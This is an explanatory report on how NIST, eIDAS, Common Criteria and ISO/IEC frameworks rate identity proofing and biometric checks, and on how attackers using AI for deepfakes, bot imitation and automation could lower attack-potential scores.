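# Rating identity assurance against attackers who use AI

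## What identity assurance levels promise

Identity assurance is the confidence an online service can have that a person is who they claim to be. A website cannot examine a visitor and their papers in person, so it runs checks over the network, and an identity assurance framework grades how much confidence those checks justify. In the United States, the framework is *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), four volumes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards. Federal agencies must apply it to their online services, except for national security systems, and companies and state governments may adopt it. NIST published the current edition, the fourth, in July 2025, its first major revision since 2017.

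The guidelines grade identity proofing and authentication separately. Identity proofing happens at enrolment and establishes that an applicant is the real person they claim to be. Authentication happens at each later login and establishes that the person logging in is the one who enrolled. Proofing has three identity assurance levels (IAL1 to IAL3), and authentication has three authentication assurance levels (AAL1 to AAL3). IAL2 is the highest proofing level an applicant can reach without visiting a site the provider controls.

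### One applicant at IAL2

Suppose a woman uses her own phone at home to change the bank account into which a government agency pays her benefits. The agency relies on a credential service provider (CSP), which may be a separate company, to check her identity (known as proofing) and manage how she logs in. The agency is called the relying party (RP) because it accepts the provider's word about who she is. The proofing volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) calls her route "remote unattended". Software handles the whole process, and the provider doesn't control her phone or the room she is in.

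She begins by typing in her details. The provider must collect a government identifier, such as a Social Security or driving licence number, and NIST recommends collecting a name, date of birth and address as well. At this point the provider uses these details only to single out one person among everyone it serves. It cannot treat them as proof, because a thief may know them too. NIST bars providers from verifying applicants by quizzing them on personal facts, and under its *Identity Proofing Requirements*, knowing a Social Security number does not count as evidence of identity. While she types, the provider's software also checks for automated attacks, as the same document requires.

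Next she has to show evidence. NIST sorts evidence into fair, strong and superior, according to how carefully the issuer worked, how well a provider can check the item, and whether it can tie the item to its holder. Under NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements*, an IAL2 applicant needs one superior item, or two strong ones, or a strong one and a fair one. Her driving licence is strong: the issuer follows written procedures under public oversight, and the card carries her portrait. Her mobile phone account is fair. (Superior evidence must, among other things, hold data that the issuer has digitally signed, as the chip in an e-passport does.)

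The applicant photographs her driver's licence. Software examines the image for security features and signs of tampering, compares any barcode with the printed text, and checks for signs that the camera captured a physical card. The provider then checks her details against an authoritative record, such as state motor vehicle department data, and confirms with a reliable source that the person named has not died.

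These checks show that the licence looks genuine and matches a living person, but not that the woman holding the phone is that person. So the provider asks for a selfie, and a face-matching algorithm compares it with the portrait on the licence. NIST caps the algorithm's error rates. The provider also runs presentation attack detection (PAD), commonly called a liveness check, "to confirm the genuine presence of a live human being". IAL2 also requires the provider to verify that she owns every item she has presented, so the provider sends a random code of at least six digits to her phone number and she types it back.

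The provider opens an account for her and sends a notice to a postal address or phone number that it has already validated, explaining how to object if the recipient never applied. If she is an impostor, this notice may be the first the real licence holder hears of the application. Last, she registers an authenticator, which is something she controls and can use to log in, such as a cryptographic key on her phone. NIST wants providers to encourage people to register at least two.

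### Proofing against login

When she returns a month later, the provider checks only whether she controls the authenticator on the account, and passes the result to the agency. NIST describes this as reasonable assurance that today's visitor is the same one who came before. An impostor who gets through enrolment can therefore keep logging in, and even a very strong login will protect the impostor's account. It also makes sense for a service with pseudonymous users to require very strong logins without learning anyone's name.

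| Level | Core requirement | Attacks it should limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IAL1 | One piece of evidence; face matching optional | Highly scalable attacks, invented identities, use of stolen personal data |
| IAL2 | More evidence, stricter checks, proof of owning each item | Scaled and targeted attacks, basic forgery and theft of evidence, basic social engineering |
| IAL3 | Session on site with a trained agent; a biometric sample kept on file | Sophisticated attacks, advanced forgery and theft, advanced social engineering |
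| AAL1 | One factor is enough, such as a password | Password-focused attacks, with minimal protection |
| AAL2 | Two different factors; a phishing-resistant option on offer | Replay of an earlier login; phishing, for users who take that option |
| AAL3 | Two factors, including a key that cannot leave its hardware | Phishing; theft of login secrets from the service that checks them |

Social engineering means deceiving people into giving access, and phishing does this by luring them to a counterfeit site. NIST also uses a third scale to grade how a provider conveys its results to a relying party.

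In the table, NIST describes the attackers for proofing, with words such as "basic", "targeted" and "sophisticated", but for login it mostly prescribes mechanisms. Part of the reason is that a login can rely on a secret. NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* accepts a face or fingerprint at login only together with a physical authenticator, because a face is not secret. At enrolment the woman and the provider usually share no secret, so the provider has to rely on documents, records and appearance. Imitation therefore threatens proofing more directly than it threatens login.

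### How a service picks its level

The relying party chooses the level, and it starts from harm. Under the procedure in NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management*, an agency describes its service and sorts the users into groups according to what each group can do. For every group it then asks what would follow if an impostor got in as a member. It must consider at least five kinds of harm:

- degraded delivery of the agency's mission
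- damage to trust, standing or reputation
- unauthorised access to information
- financial loss or liability
- loss of life, or danger to safety, health or the environment

The agency rates each as low (a limited adverse effect), moderate (a serious one) or high (a severe or catastrophic one). It must count harm to people who never use the service, such as those who drink the water from a treatment plant with online controls. It then combines the ratings into one, for example by taking the highest. Low impact gives IAL1 and AAL1, moderate gives IAL2 and AAL2, and high gives IAL3 and AAL3.

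NIST gives the example of a tax service with three user groups: citizens who check their own returns, preparers who file for clients, and administrators who assign privileges. An impostor posing as a citizen reaches one household's data, but one posing as an administrator could let anybody in, so administrators may well need a higher level on the same website. The proofing and login levels can also differ. A low-impact service might settle on IAL1 and still need AAL2, because a US executive order requires several authentication factors wherever citizens can reach personal data online. Proofing isn't needed at all if the service doesn't need personal information.

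The woman changing her payment details is a typical IAL2 case. NIST's profile for that level describes users who can view and change financial information, including where a direct deposit goes, and could therefore commit fraud directly through the application.

The mapping does not consider how hard an attack is. If forging a face on video became a hundred times cheaper, the benefits agency would rate the same harms and arrive at the same IAL2. The agency considers attackers only afterwards, in a step called tailoring, where it must assess whether the level's controls will withstand the specific threats it faces. It may add controls, or lower the level if its environment looks safer than most. NIST does not require the assessment to change anything, but agencies must also keep monitoring new threats and fraud tactics and regularly assess their defences against them. NIST says it is impractical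 to design levels that cover every threat an organisation will meet. So when attacks get cheaper, either NIST has to change what IAL2 contains or each agency has to notice and compensate on its own.

### Where a fake can enter

Now put an impostor on the woman's path, someone who has her details and wants her payments.

At the selfie step, the impostor might attempt a presentation attack, which means showing the phone's real camera a fake face, such as a printed photo, a face on another screen or a mask. The camera accurately records what is in front of it, so the liveness check has to detect that the face is not live.

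In an injection attack, the attacker inserts forged media between the camera's sensor and the software that checks it, so the provider receives a file that falsely appears to have come from a camera. The licence photo and the selfie are equally exposed to this. The problem is especially hard for remote proofing because the phone belongs to the applicant, and the provider can only tell indirectly what is happening on it.

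A deepfake is an AI-generated or AI-altered image, video or voice that shows a person doing or saying something they did not do or say. An attacker can play a deepfake on a screen in front of the camera, which is a presentation attack, or feed it into the system behind the camera, which is an injection attack. The difference matters for testing because a check that looks for the edges or glare of a screen will find neither in an injected video. NIST writes that many emerging attacks on remote proofing pair injection with generative AI tools, and that every type of remote proofing is vulnerable in some way. Liveness checks help because an injected video still has to get past them, but NIST does not consider them sufficient.

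Behavioural biometrics means recognising a person, or telling a person from a program, by patterns of typing, pointing, touch or motion. NIST's *Glossary* lists keystroke cadence, screen pressure and the angle at which someone holds a phone among the examples. While the woman fills in the enrolment form, the provider has no record of her habits, so it can only check whether a human or a program is typing. At later logins it can also check whether the typing is hers. NIST likewise requires behavioural analytics during proofing to detect automated attacks, not to identify anyone. At login, signals of possible fraud may prompt extra checks, but they neither raise the AAL nor replace a factor.

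### Three kinds of help from AI

A model-assisted attacker, meaning one who uses AI in an attempt, can get three rather different kinds of help from it.

The most familiar way attackers use AI is **making media**, such as a face, a voice or an image of a licence. They can use these fakes against document inspection, the selfie match, the liveness check and, if the provider uses video calls, the employee who watches them. AI reduces the skill needed to make a single convincing fake.

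**Imitating behaviour** requires no images, so a provider with an excellent defence against forged video could still be vulnerable to it. A program that types, moves the pointer and hesitates the way people do undermines bot detection, and one that reproduces a particular person's habits undermines login checks that recognise users by those habits.

**Doing the work** covers planning an attempt, finding flaws in the provider's software, and repeating attempts at scale while adjusting to what failed. A flaw in the software may let an attacker bypass a check that no fake would pass. When AI does this work, fraud is also no longer limited by a person's time. A fake that rarely works becomes much more useful when software can try it ten thousand times, rather than a person trying it twice in an afternoon, unless the provider notices the repetition.

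These are separable. An attacker may have one without the others, and a test that covers deepfakes has examined only the first.

According to NIST, attackers need "better capabilities" and more resources to defeat a higher login level. The identity proofing levels are likewise defined by the attacks they resist. IAL2 protects against "basic" falsification of evidence and IAL3 against "advanced" falsification, and what counts as basic depends on what attackers currently find easy. Suppose anyone could make a convincing fake video of a face, which once took a specialist. If IAL2 is a list of controls, a provider that performs them still delivers IAL2, but the level gives less protection than it did. If it is a promise of resistance to attack, the provider has to strengthen its checks to stay at IAL2. NIST's text supports both readings, since it calls the levels "baseline control sets" and also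 describes them by the attacks they are meant to limit.

The answer can differ between accounts with the same grade. The woman could have reached IAL2 without a selfie if the provider had posted a code to an address it had confirmed with an authoritative source, or accepted a digitally signed credential held in a wallet on her phone. NIST judges that posted codes deter high-volume attacks and delay the attacker's payoff, but leave openings for relatives and for mail-forwarding fraud. A generated face does not help an attacker intercept the post. NIST requires providers to record which pathway each person took and make that available to relying parties, and it expects the options a provider offers to give comparable assurance overall. That comparison depends on how difficult each kind of attack is. If imitating a face becomes easy while attacks on the other pathways stay hard, it is unclear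 how much resistance the shared level promises.

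## Which attacker a level is rated against

The protection claimed for an assurance level depends on the attacker it was designed to resist. NIST's proofing volume describes attackers in a table of threats and in the short definitions of the three identity assurance levels.

### The threats NIST lists

The table appears in NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations*. It covers seven threats to enrolment and pairs each one with an example and a set of countermeasures. This is a shortened version:

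| Threat | NIST's example | Some of the countermeasures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated enrolment attempts | Bots use stolen data to file benefits claims | Bot detection, confirmation codes, liveness checks |
| Evidence falsification | A fake driving licence | Inspection of security features, checks against authoritative records |
| Synthetic identity fraud | A credit card opened in an invented name to start a credit file | Record checks, including death records; face matching |
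| Identity theft | A stolen passport | Face matching, liveness checks, confirmation codes, notice to the real owner |
| Social engineering | A fake employer collects an applicant's identity documents | Staff trained to notice coercion, notices to applicants, on-site proofing |
| False claims | Someone pretends to live in a state to get its benefits | Limits on where traffic comes from, record checks |
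| Video or image injection | A deepfake impersonates the person on a stolen licence | Liveness checks, authentication of the camera, analysis of incoming files for forgery |

The deepfake in the last row is the table's only example of AI use. NIST says the section has no controls for AI "as a discrete threat type" because its countermeasures target particular threats, such as forged documents, that an attacker may carry out or scale up with AI tools.

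That approach is sound for some of the countermeasures. When a provider checks with a motor vehicle department that a licence number, name and date of birth belong together, a card with invented details fails however it was made. A code sent to the real owner's phone doesn't depend on appearances either, though an attacker can still talk the owner into reading it out. Other countermeasures, including bot detection, video analysis and inspection of a card's printed features, work only if a fake leaves detectable signs, and better tools leave fewer. An attack listed in the table can therefore become much easier to carry out from one year to the next while its description stays the same.

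The table also omits some ways an attacker can use AI. NIST sorts threats into four categories (impersonation, false representation, social engineering and attacks on infrastructure) and leaves the last to ordinary computer security, such as intrusion protection and independent audits. So the proofing volume covers the use of AI to forge a licence, but not to find a flaw in the provider's servers.

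NIST distinguishes the levels with words such as "highly scalable", "basic" and "sophisticated", but never states how skilled the attacker is, how long they work or how much they can spend.

Suppose a tester gets a forged licence past an IAL2 provider. The provider could reply that the forgery was advanced, and that IAL2 protects only against basic ones. The definitions don't settle the argument. NIST also labels the introduction, which contains the definitions, and the section with the threat table as "informative", meaning that they are not mandatory for compliance. The mandatory sections list the controls, so for compliance purposes IAL2 is a list of controls rather than a promise of resistance.

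### Putting a score on an attack

The Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of IT products, describe the attacker more explicitly. They grade each attack by the effort it takes, which they call its attack potential. The scoring rules are in the evaluators' manual, *CEM:2022* (2022). ISO/IEC 18045:2022 has the same content, according to the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025).

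An evaluator adds up points for five factors:

| Factor | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Time to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, three months 10, rising to 19 beyond six months |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
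| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

A proficient person is familiar with how products of this type behave. An expert also knows the underlying algorithms and the techniques for devising new attacks. The knowledge factor reflects how closely the developer guards the information the attacker needs. Restricted information is shared under non-disclosure agreements, while only a few individuals hold critical information. The window of opportunity is how much access to the product the attack requires, and "easy" means less than a day of access and fewer than ten samples. Standard equipment is anything the attacker can readily get, including downloads. Specialised equipment takes some effort to acquire, and bespoke equipment has to be made to order or has controlled distribution.

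An attack with a total of up to 9 points is graded basic, 10 to 13 enhanced-basic, 14 to 19 moderate, 20 to 24 high, and 25 or more beyond high.

Before the evaluation, the developer chooses how strong an attacker the product should withstand, on a scale of five components from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. The first two require resistance to basic attackers, AVA_VAN.3 to enhanced-basic, AVA_VAN.4 to moderate and AVA_VAN.5 to high. The evaluator then looks for attacks that work and scores them. The product fails if any successful attack scores at or below the required grade. In the manual's example, a developer has chosen AVA_VAN.5 and the evaluator breaks the product with an attack that scores 21 points. An attack with that score requires a high-grade attacker, so the product withstands attackers only up to moderate and fails.

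These two uses of the grades are easy to confuse. A product that can be broken by a moderate attack is rated as resisting enhanced-basic attackers, one grade below moderate.

The manual describes its values as "not mathematically proven" and notes that they may need adjusting for particular technologies. It allows evaluators to choose values in between when a case falls near a boundary. It discusses motivation but leaves it out of the sum, because an attacker's motives are hard to turn into a probability of attack. A buyer can therefore use a score to judge how much work an attack takes, but not whether anyone will attempt it.

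### The same product with two scores

In a hypothetical case, an expert (6 points) can complete an attack within a month (4) using restricted information about the product (3), easy access to it (1) and specialised equipment (4). AI then lets a proficient person complete the same attack in a week.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expertise | Expert, 6 | Proficient, 3 |
| Time | Up to a month, 4 | Up to a week, 1 |
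| Knowledge of the product | Restricted, 3 | Restricted, 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy, 1 | Easy, 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised, 4 | Specialised, 4 |
| Total | 18, moderate | 12, enhanced-basic |

Before AI, the product resisted enhanced-basic attackers and met AVA_VAN.3, assuming no easier attack worked. Once attackers use AI, the unchanged product resists only basic attackers and can meet AVA_VAN.2 at most.

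Whether the grade changes depends on the attack's original score. Here it takes both reductions, because either one alone would leave the total at 15, which is still moderate. A product whose lowest-scoring successful attack scored 14 would drop a grade if that attack lost one point. In the original example, if a layman could do the work in a day, the total would be 8, and the product would not meet even AVA_VAN.1. An evaluator who thought that AI brings a proficient person only part of the way to expert level could pick in-between values, say 5 for expertise and 2 for time. The total would then be 15, and the grade would not change.

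The savings in time and skill in this example are assumptions. The points table shows what would follow if AI cut the work from a month for an expert to a week for a proficient person, but not whether AI does so for any particular product. Finding that out requires timing people of known skill as they run the attack with and without AI.

### Attacker grades in European law

The European Union has written these grades into law. Its eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic identification across borders, has three assurance levels called low, substantial and high. They apply to an "electronic identification means", which is whatever a person uses to prove their identity online, such as a national identity card with a chip. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1502* (2015) sets out the technical requirements.

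At each level, the login mechanism must make it "highly unlikely" that an attacker with a stated attack potential can subvert it. That potential is enhanced-basic for the low level, moderate for substantial and high for high. At the high level, the card or other means must itself also protect against duplication, tampering and attackers with high attack potential. Unlike NIST's descriptions of attackers, these are requirements, so a mechanism that stops meeting one no longer qualifies for its level.

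The six-point reduction therefore has legal consequences. On the Common Criteria's points, a mechanism whose lowest-scoring successful attack is rated 18 can be low but not substantial, because a moderate attacker can defeat it. At 12 points it does not qualify even as low. A mechanism that starts at 22 points is substantial, and the same reduction takes it to 16, which makes it low. This assumes that the attack-potential grades mean what they mean in the Common Criteria. The regulation uses the same terms, but it does not list attack potential among its definitions or put a figure on "highly unlikely".

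However, European law specifies the attacker only for logins, and not for enrolment, where imitation is the greater threat. For identity proofing at enrolment, the Commission's levels describe only the evidence and the checks on it. At the low level, the evidence "can be assumed to be genuine". At substantial, the usual route is to check that the evidence is genuine or that an authoritative source knows of it, and someone must have taken steps to minimise the risk of a false identity. At high, the usual route adds a comparison of one or more of the applicant's physical characteristics with an authoritative source. Even for logins, the Commission's examples of attacks are guessing, eavesdropping, replay and manipulation of communications. The list is open-ended, but it does not mention imitating a person.

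### NIST's unfinished measure of effort

NIST once set out to measure attacker effort itself, for biometrics used at login. In August 2016 it released a discussion draft, *SOFA-B* (Strength of Function for Authenticators for Biometrics). The aim was to let an organisation compare authentication systems and match them to its risks. *Strength of Function for Authenticators (SOFA)*, an overview by Elaine Newton of NIST, says the project started from password entropy, which measures how hard passwords are to guess, and strength of function, a notion from the Common Criteria.

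A face has no equivalent of password length, so NIST proposed an equation with three components. NIST's *Strength of Function for Authenticators*, the draft's introductory note, lists them as the false match rate, the error rate of the liveness check, and the effort an attack requires. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that the matcher wrongly accepts.

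A laboratory can measure the two error rates by counting, but NIST did not know how to handle effort. It first asked reviewers how to evaluate effort, quantify it and include it in the overall strength. NIST has since archived the project's page, *Strength of function for authenticators*, which still has a notice that staff are reviewing comments and will release updates soon.

NIST left open how to measure the effort needed to fool a biometric system, which is the problem that matters most for AI. Better forgery tools reduce that effort, but they don't change the false match rate, which describes people who make no attempt to look like anyone else. Without a measure of effort, two face systems with identical error rates would look equally strong even if a teenager with a phone could fool one and only a well-equipped laboratory could fool the other.

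### Ratings built for biometrics

Standards bodies outside the United States have gone further. *Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (ISO/IEC 19989, 2020), published jointly by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, extends the Common Criteria method to systems that recognise faces, fingerprints and similar traits. It adds evaluation work on recognition errors and liveness checks, and includes vulnerability analysis and attack potential specific to each type of biometric.

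Public testing has concentrated on the bottom of the scale. In 2023 the Biometrics Security iTC, an expert group that writes Common Criteria tests for biometric products, sent NIST comments on a draft of the current guidelines. The group wrote that its public liveness tests, which cover fingerprints, eyes, faces and veins, were aimed at a basic attack potential, and that it was starting work on a second set for enhanced-basic attackers. Passing the first set shows that a product withstands basic attacks, but the 12-point attack in the example above is beyond that range.

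The first working draft of ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025) gives a more detailed rating. The planned standard is for testing defences against forged media that an attacker inserts into the data stream after the camera. The numbers may change before publication, but the draft shows how a group of specialists would adapt attack potential to a face check. It modifies the Common Criteria's five factors and adds two.

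One addition is access to the victim's biometric data. A face, voice or signature scores 0 because an attacker can collect it from the web and social networks without meeting the victim. An iris image that takes special equipment and the victim's full cooperation scores 8. The other addition is the degree of scrutiny. An attack that nobody watches scores 0, and a quick remote check by a trained operator adds 2 or 3 points. A security agent who stands next to the applicant and checks thoroughly can make an attack "not practical", in which case the evaluator doesn't score it.

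The draft also follows smartcard testing in splitting each attack into two phases. Discovery means inventing the attack and showing that it succeeds, and exploitation means repeating it against a system in use. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) makes the same separation, which it connects to what happens once someone publishes a script on the internet. Smartcard evaluators then add the points of both phases, and the ISO/IEC draft does the same, which makes its scale longer: an attack needs 10 points to count as basic, 20 for enhanced-basic, 30 for moderate and 40 for high.

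On the draft's scale, discovering the attack in the earlier example scores 15, because it takes an expert (5) most of a month (6) with restricted information (2) and specialised equipment (2). Suppose that a proficient person (2) can then repeat it in less than a day (3) with the same type of equipment (4), which scores 9. All the other factors score zero, so the total is 24, or enhanced-basic.

Suppose that with AI a proficient person discovers the attack in a working week, and a layperson repeats it within an hour. Discovery falls to 9 points, and exploitation falls to 4 because only the equipment still adds points there. The total of 13 rates as basic, so the product again drops a grade even though it hasn't changed.

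The total of 24 points describes an attacker who carries out both phases alone. Someone who receives the finished method from another attacker faces only the 9 points of the second phase, or 4 with AI. The draft is also more sensitive to speed than the Common Criteria are. In the Common Criteria's table, every attack that takes up to a day scores 0 for time, so cutting an attack from eight hours to eight minutes doesn't change its score. In the draft, going from under a day to under an hour takes 3 points off the exploitation phase. For a fraudster who wants to open a thousand accounts, the effort needed for each repetition matters most.

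Neither scale has a factor for how many times an attacker can repeat an attack. NIST's definitions cover scaled attacks at IAL1 and IAL2 but have no measure of skill or time. An attack that is hard to invent but trivial to repeat ten thousand times would get a reassuring score under the Common Criteria, while under NIST's definitions it would be one of the scaled attacks that even IAL2 should limit.

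### Which factors AI lowers

The example assumed that AI reduces the expertise and time an attack requires and does not affect the other factors. That is a reasonable first guess, but each factor needs closer examination.

Expertise seems the clearest case, and the Common Criteria manual already allows for people creating and freely distributing attack tools that take little expertise to use, as sometimes happens. But under the manual's rules, when an attack calls for several types of expertise, the evaluator normally scores the highest. Suppose an attacker has to make a convincing video of a face and then get it into a phone's camera software. If AI lets a layman do the first job but the second still takes an expert, the score for expertise stays at 6. AI lowers this score only when it helps with the step that takes the most expertise. Progress in deepfakes, which gets most of the attention,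 may therefore change a rating less than progress in AI that finds and exploits flaws in software.

AI can shorten the time an attacker needs to research and build an attack, but not the wait when a provider makes applicants wait a day between failed attempts. The time factor could therefore fall a long way for an attack that is mostly preparation. If the attack consists mostly of attempts against the live service, the provider's limits determine how long it takes.

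The access score depends on similar limits. Anyone can open a benefits agency's enrolment page, so an attacker who can try as often as they like scores 0 for access, with or without AI. The score rises only if the provider restricts attempts or notices patterns in them. An attacker might get round this by practising on a copy of the system. The Common Criteria allow for attacks that need much offline work but only brief contact with the target, and AI that does the offline work well would make those attacks more attractive.

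The effect of AI on the points for knowledge of the product is harder to judge. The points reflect how well the developer guards its information. AI doesn't change that, but it might make a confidential design document unnecessary. If a program can work out from outside how a liveness check reaches its decisions, the attacker no longer needs restricted information, and the 3 points don't apply. Whether current systems can do this for a particular product has to be tested.

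The Common Criteria's examples of specialised equipment include both power analysis tools and extensive attack scripts. AI can write scripts but doesn't supply laboratory instruments, so an attack that depends on purpose-built software may lose all its equipment points, while one that depends on purpose-built hardware keeps most of them.

Of the two factors in the ISO/IEC draft, access to a face already scores 0, so AI cannot lower it. Under the other factor, scrutiny, the points for a remote operator depend only on the operator's presence, so an operator whom deepfakes fool every time earns the product as many points as one who catches them all. An attacker cannot use generated video on an agent who stands next to the applicant, which is one reason an on-site session at IAL3 is a different sort of defence.

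In the original example, if AI reduced the points for skill and time to zero, the attack would still rate 8 points: 3 for restricted knowledge, 1 for access and 4 for equipment. The provider has some control over the first two, through what it publishes and how many attempts it allows. The equipment points depend on whether the equipment is software that AI can write.

### How an evaluator would score AI today

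None of these frameworks contains a rule for scoring AI help. The Common Criteria's points table has no entry for it, and neither does the ISO/IEC draft, although the draft's list of abbreviations includes AI. An evaluator has to apply general rules written for other purposes.

The Common Criteria's manual already points towards counting AI. Its factors can replace one another, as when equipment or expertise saves time, and evaluators are meant to use the less "expensive" combination in the exploitation phase. If that combination involves AI, it seems to be the one to score. This only works if the evaluator knows about the AI method and has the tools to try it.

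The AI model itself is also hard to classify. It fits most naturally under equipment. A model that anyone can download or use on a website meets the definition of standard equipment and adds no points. A model that its developer gives only to selected customers looks more like bespoke equipment, whose distribution is controlled, and adds 7 points. In the example, if the proficient attacker needs such a restricted model to finish in a week, the equipment score rises from 4 to 7 and the total from 12 to 15. The attack is moderate again, and the product keeps its rating. The product would lose that rating when a model of similar ability became public, and the product's maker does not control when that happens.

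The manual has one passage about new technology, which covers composed products, where a developer builds on a component that has already passed an evaluation. Evaluators of the new product may skip weaknesses that were public when the component was evaluated, unless the effort of exploiting them has clearly and significantly dropped. The manual mentions "some new technology" as a possible reason for such a drop, and AI would qualify if it had that effect. But the passage applies to the evaluation of a new composed product and does not require anyone to re-evaluate products already in use. The ISO/IEC draft addresses change over time in a single note, which states that the level of an attack can vary.

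Old evaluation reports may also be a poor guide to which products are now at risk. Evaluators record attacks that are too demanding to count against a product as residual vulnerabilities. The Swedish defence procurement agency FMV runs a Common Criteria certification scheme, and its *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment* requires evaluators to report these only if they are in the next grade above the one the product resists. At AVA_VAN.2, where a product has to withstand basic attackers, that means enhanced-basic attacks. The 18-point attack from the example is two grades up, so the report need not contain it. If a layman with AI could later carry it out in a day, for 8 points, it would defeat the product at the level it had passed, and a buyer might not find it in the report.

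## What a measured failure rate does and does not say

An attack-potential score describes how much work an attack takes, whereas NIST's limits for biometrics apply to how often a check makes a mistake. Whether a low error rate means strong resistance depends on who tried to get past the check in the laboratory test.

### Five error rates

When the woman in the earlier example sends her selfie, the face matcher and the liveness check each give it a score and compare that score with a threshold. Each check can wrongly accept or wrongly reject a selfie, which makes four error rates. A fifth rate covers the whole system.

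| Rate | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| False match rate (FMR) | Comparisons between different people that the matcher accepts ÷ all comparisons between different people |
| False non-match rate (FNMR) | Comparisons of a person with their own portrait that the matcher rejects ÷ all comparisons of that kind |
| Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) | Attacks of one species that the liveness check passes as genuine ÷ all attacks of that species |
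| Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) | Genuine presentations that the liveness check rejects as attacks ÷ all genuine presentations |
| Impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) | Attacks of one species that the whole system accepts ÷ all attacks of that species |

ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard for testing liveness checks, defines the last three. A species is a class of fakes made the same way, such as masks of one material that copy different people's faces.

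A fake has to get past both the liveness check and the matcher, so IAPAR equals APCER multiplied by the share of fakes passing the liveness check that the matcher also accepts. Suppose the liveness check passes 10 masks out of 100, and the matcher accepts 6 of those 10 as the victim. APCER is 10% and IAPAR is 6%. A low IAPAR can therefore mean that the liveness check is good, or only that the masks were poor likenesses. Some public tests report only liveness results, which are not directly comparable with a limit on IAPAR. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that a US Department of Homeland Security test scored products on APCER and BPCER and found wide variation.

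Laboratories measure the FMR with zero-effort impostors, who present their own face as somebody else's. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association, certifies biometric products under its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). For this certification, a laboratory collects images from volunteers and has the software compare each volunteer with all the others. The requirements note that the resulting rate gives no information about how a product would behave under a dedicated attack. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attacker who could see a matcher's scores succeeded against open-source face recognition systems in 33% to 89% of cases, at thresholds that correspond to an FMR of one in a million.

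### The limits

NIST sets separate limits for proofing and for login. "Must" marks a requirement in this table, and "should" a recommendation.

| | Remote proofing | Login |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FMR | Must be 1 in 10,000 or better | Must be 1 in 10,000 or better |
| FNMR | Must be 1 in 100 or better | Should be below 5% |
| IAPAR | Must be below 0.07 | Should be below 0.07 |
| Failed attempts in a row | No cap in the biometrics rules | 10 with a liveness check, 5 without; then a wait of at least 30 seconds before each further try, up to 100 or 50 in all |

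A face login that accepted 12% of masks would fall short of a recommendation, while a remote enrolment check with the same result would violate a requirement. NIST requires a liveness check for face login, recommends one for fingerprints and irises, and bars voice recognition.

For proofing, there is also a limit for groups: no group defined by sex, age or skin tone may have an error rate more than 25% worse than that of the whole population. If the overall false match rate is 1 in 10,000, no group's rate can be worse than 1 in 8,000. The provider must meet this limit with one fixed threshold for everybody.

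These limits are stricter than those NIST first proposed. The 2024 draft allowed an IAPAR of up to 0.15 and only recommended a liveness check for face login. The final text requires tests that conform to the ISO/IEC standard, but it does not specify which species a laboratory must try, or how many. Two products can therefore both meet the 0.07 limit after tests against quite different fakes.

### Why testers keep species apart

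IAPAR and APCER are calculated for one species at a time, because a rate pooled across species can hide a total failure on one of them. In an ISO/IEC example, a laboratory tests two systems with ten species. The first system looks better because it detects 90% of all the attacks, while the second detects 85%. But the first detects every attack from nine of the species and none from the tenth, while the second detects 85% of the attacks from each species.

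The first system is less secure. An attacker who learns about the tenth species gets in every time, but fails against the second system in 85% of attempts. The first system would be the better choice only if something kept attackers from using the tenth species. An average rate applies to an attacker who picks fakes at random, which a real attacker has no reason to do. The standard therefore also defines an APCER for each grade of attack potential, equal to the rate of the most successful species in that grade.

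### How the FIDO Alliance tests for attacks

The FIDO Alliance certifies face checks for remote identity verification, which is what the selfie is used for in IAL2 proofing. To test a product, a laboratory recruits 15 people, takes reference portraits from their identity documents, and attacks the product with fakes of those people.

The test selects 14 types of attack, called species. Six come from Level A, which covers attacks that a layperson can prepare within a day using ordinary equipment. Eight come from Level B, where an attack may take up to a week, some proficiency or better source material, and four of those eight must suit the technology of the product under test. Deepfake videos shown on a screen can fall into Level A, Level B or the harder Level C, depending on how sophisticated the software is and how much footage of the victim it needs. The test does not include Level C attacks.

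The laboratory makes one fake of each person for each species, 210 in all, and presents each fake ten times, for 150 presentations per species and 2,100 overall. Each presentation is a complete transaction, which can contain several attempts and ends when the product accepts or rejects the fake. The laboratory also has to check that its fakes are good enough likenesses to be worth testing, for instance by confirming that a system without a liveness check accepts them.

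To pass, a product may accept at most 7% of the fakes in any one species (10 of 150) and at most 4% of all fakes (84 of 2,100). Neither limit would be enough alone. With only the overall limit, a product could pass while accepting 84 of the 150 fakes in one species, or 56%, as long as it stopped all the others. With only the limit per species, it could pass while accepting 10 fakes in every species, or 140 in total.

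A pass is less impressive because the laboratory gives the vendor the recipes for the selected fakes well before testing, so the vendor can tune the product to them. By contrast, when Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) of NIST tested 82 algorithms for detecting presentation attacks in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE)*, they withheld the names of the attack types beforehand to discourage tuning. Afterwards, they disclosed only the types that several developers could detect well.

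### What a clean run supports

Suppose a laboratory presents fakes of one species 42 times and the system rejects all of them. If the true acceptance rate were 7%, the chance of 42 rejections in a row would be 0.93^42, or about 4.7%, and a higher rate would make that chance smaller. The laboratory can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 7%. With 41 attempts the chance would be 5.1%, slightly too high to support that claim.

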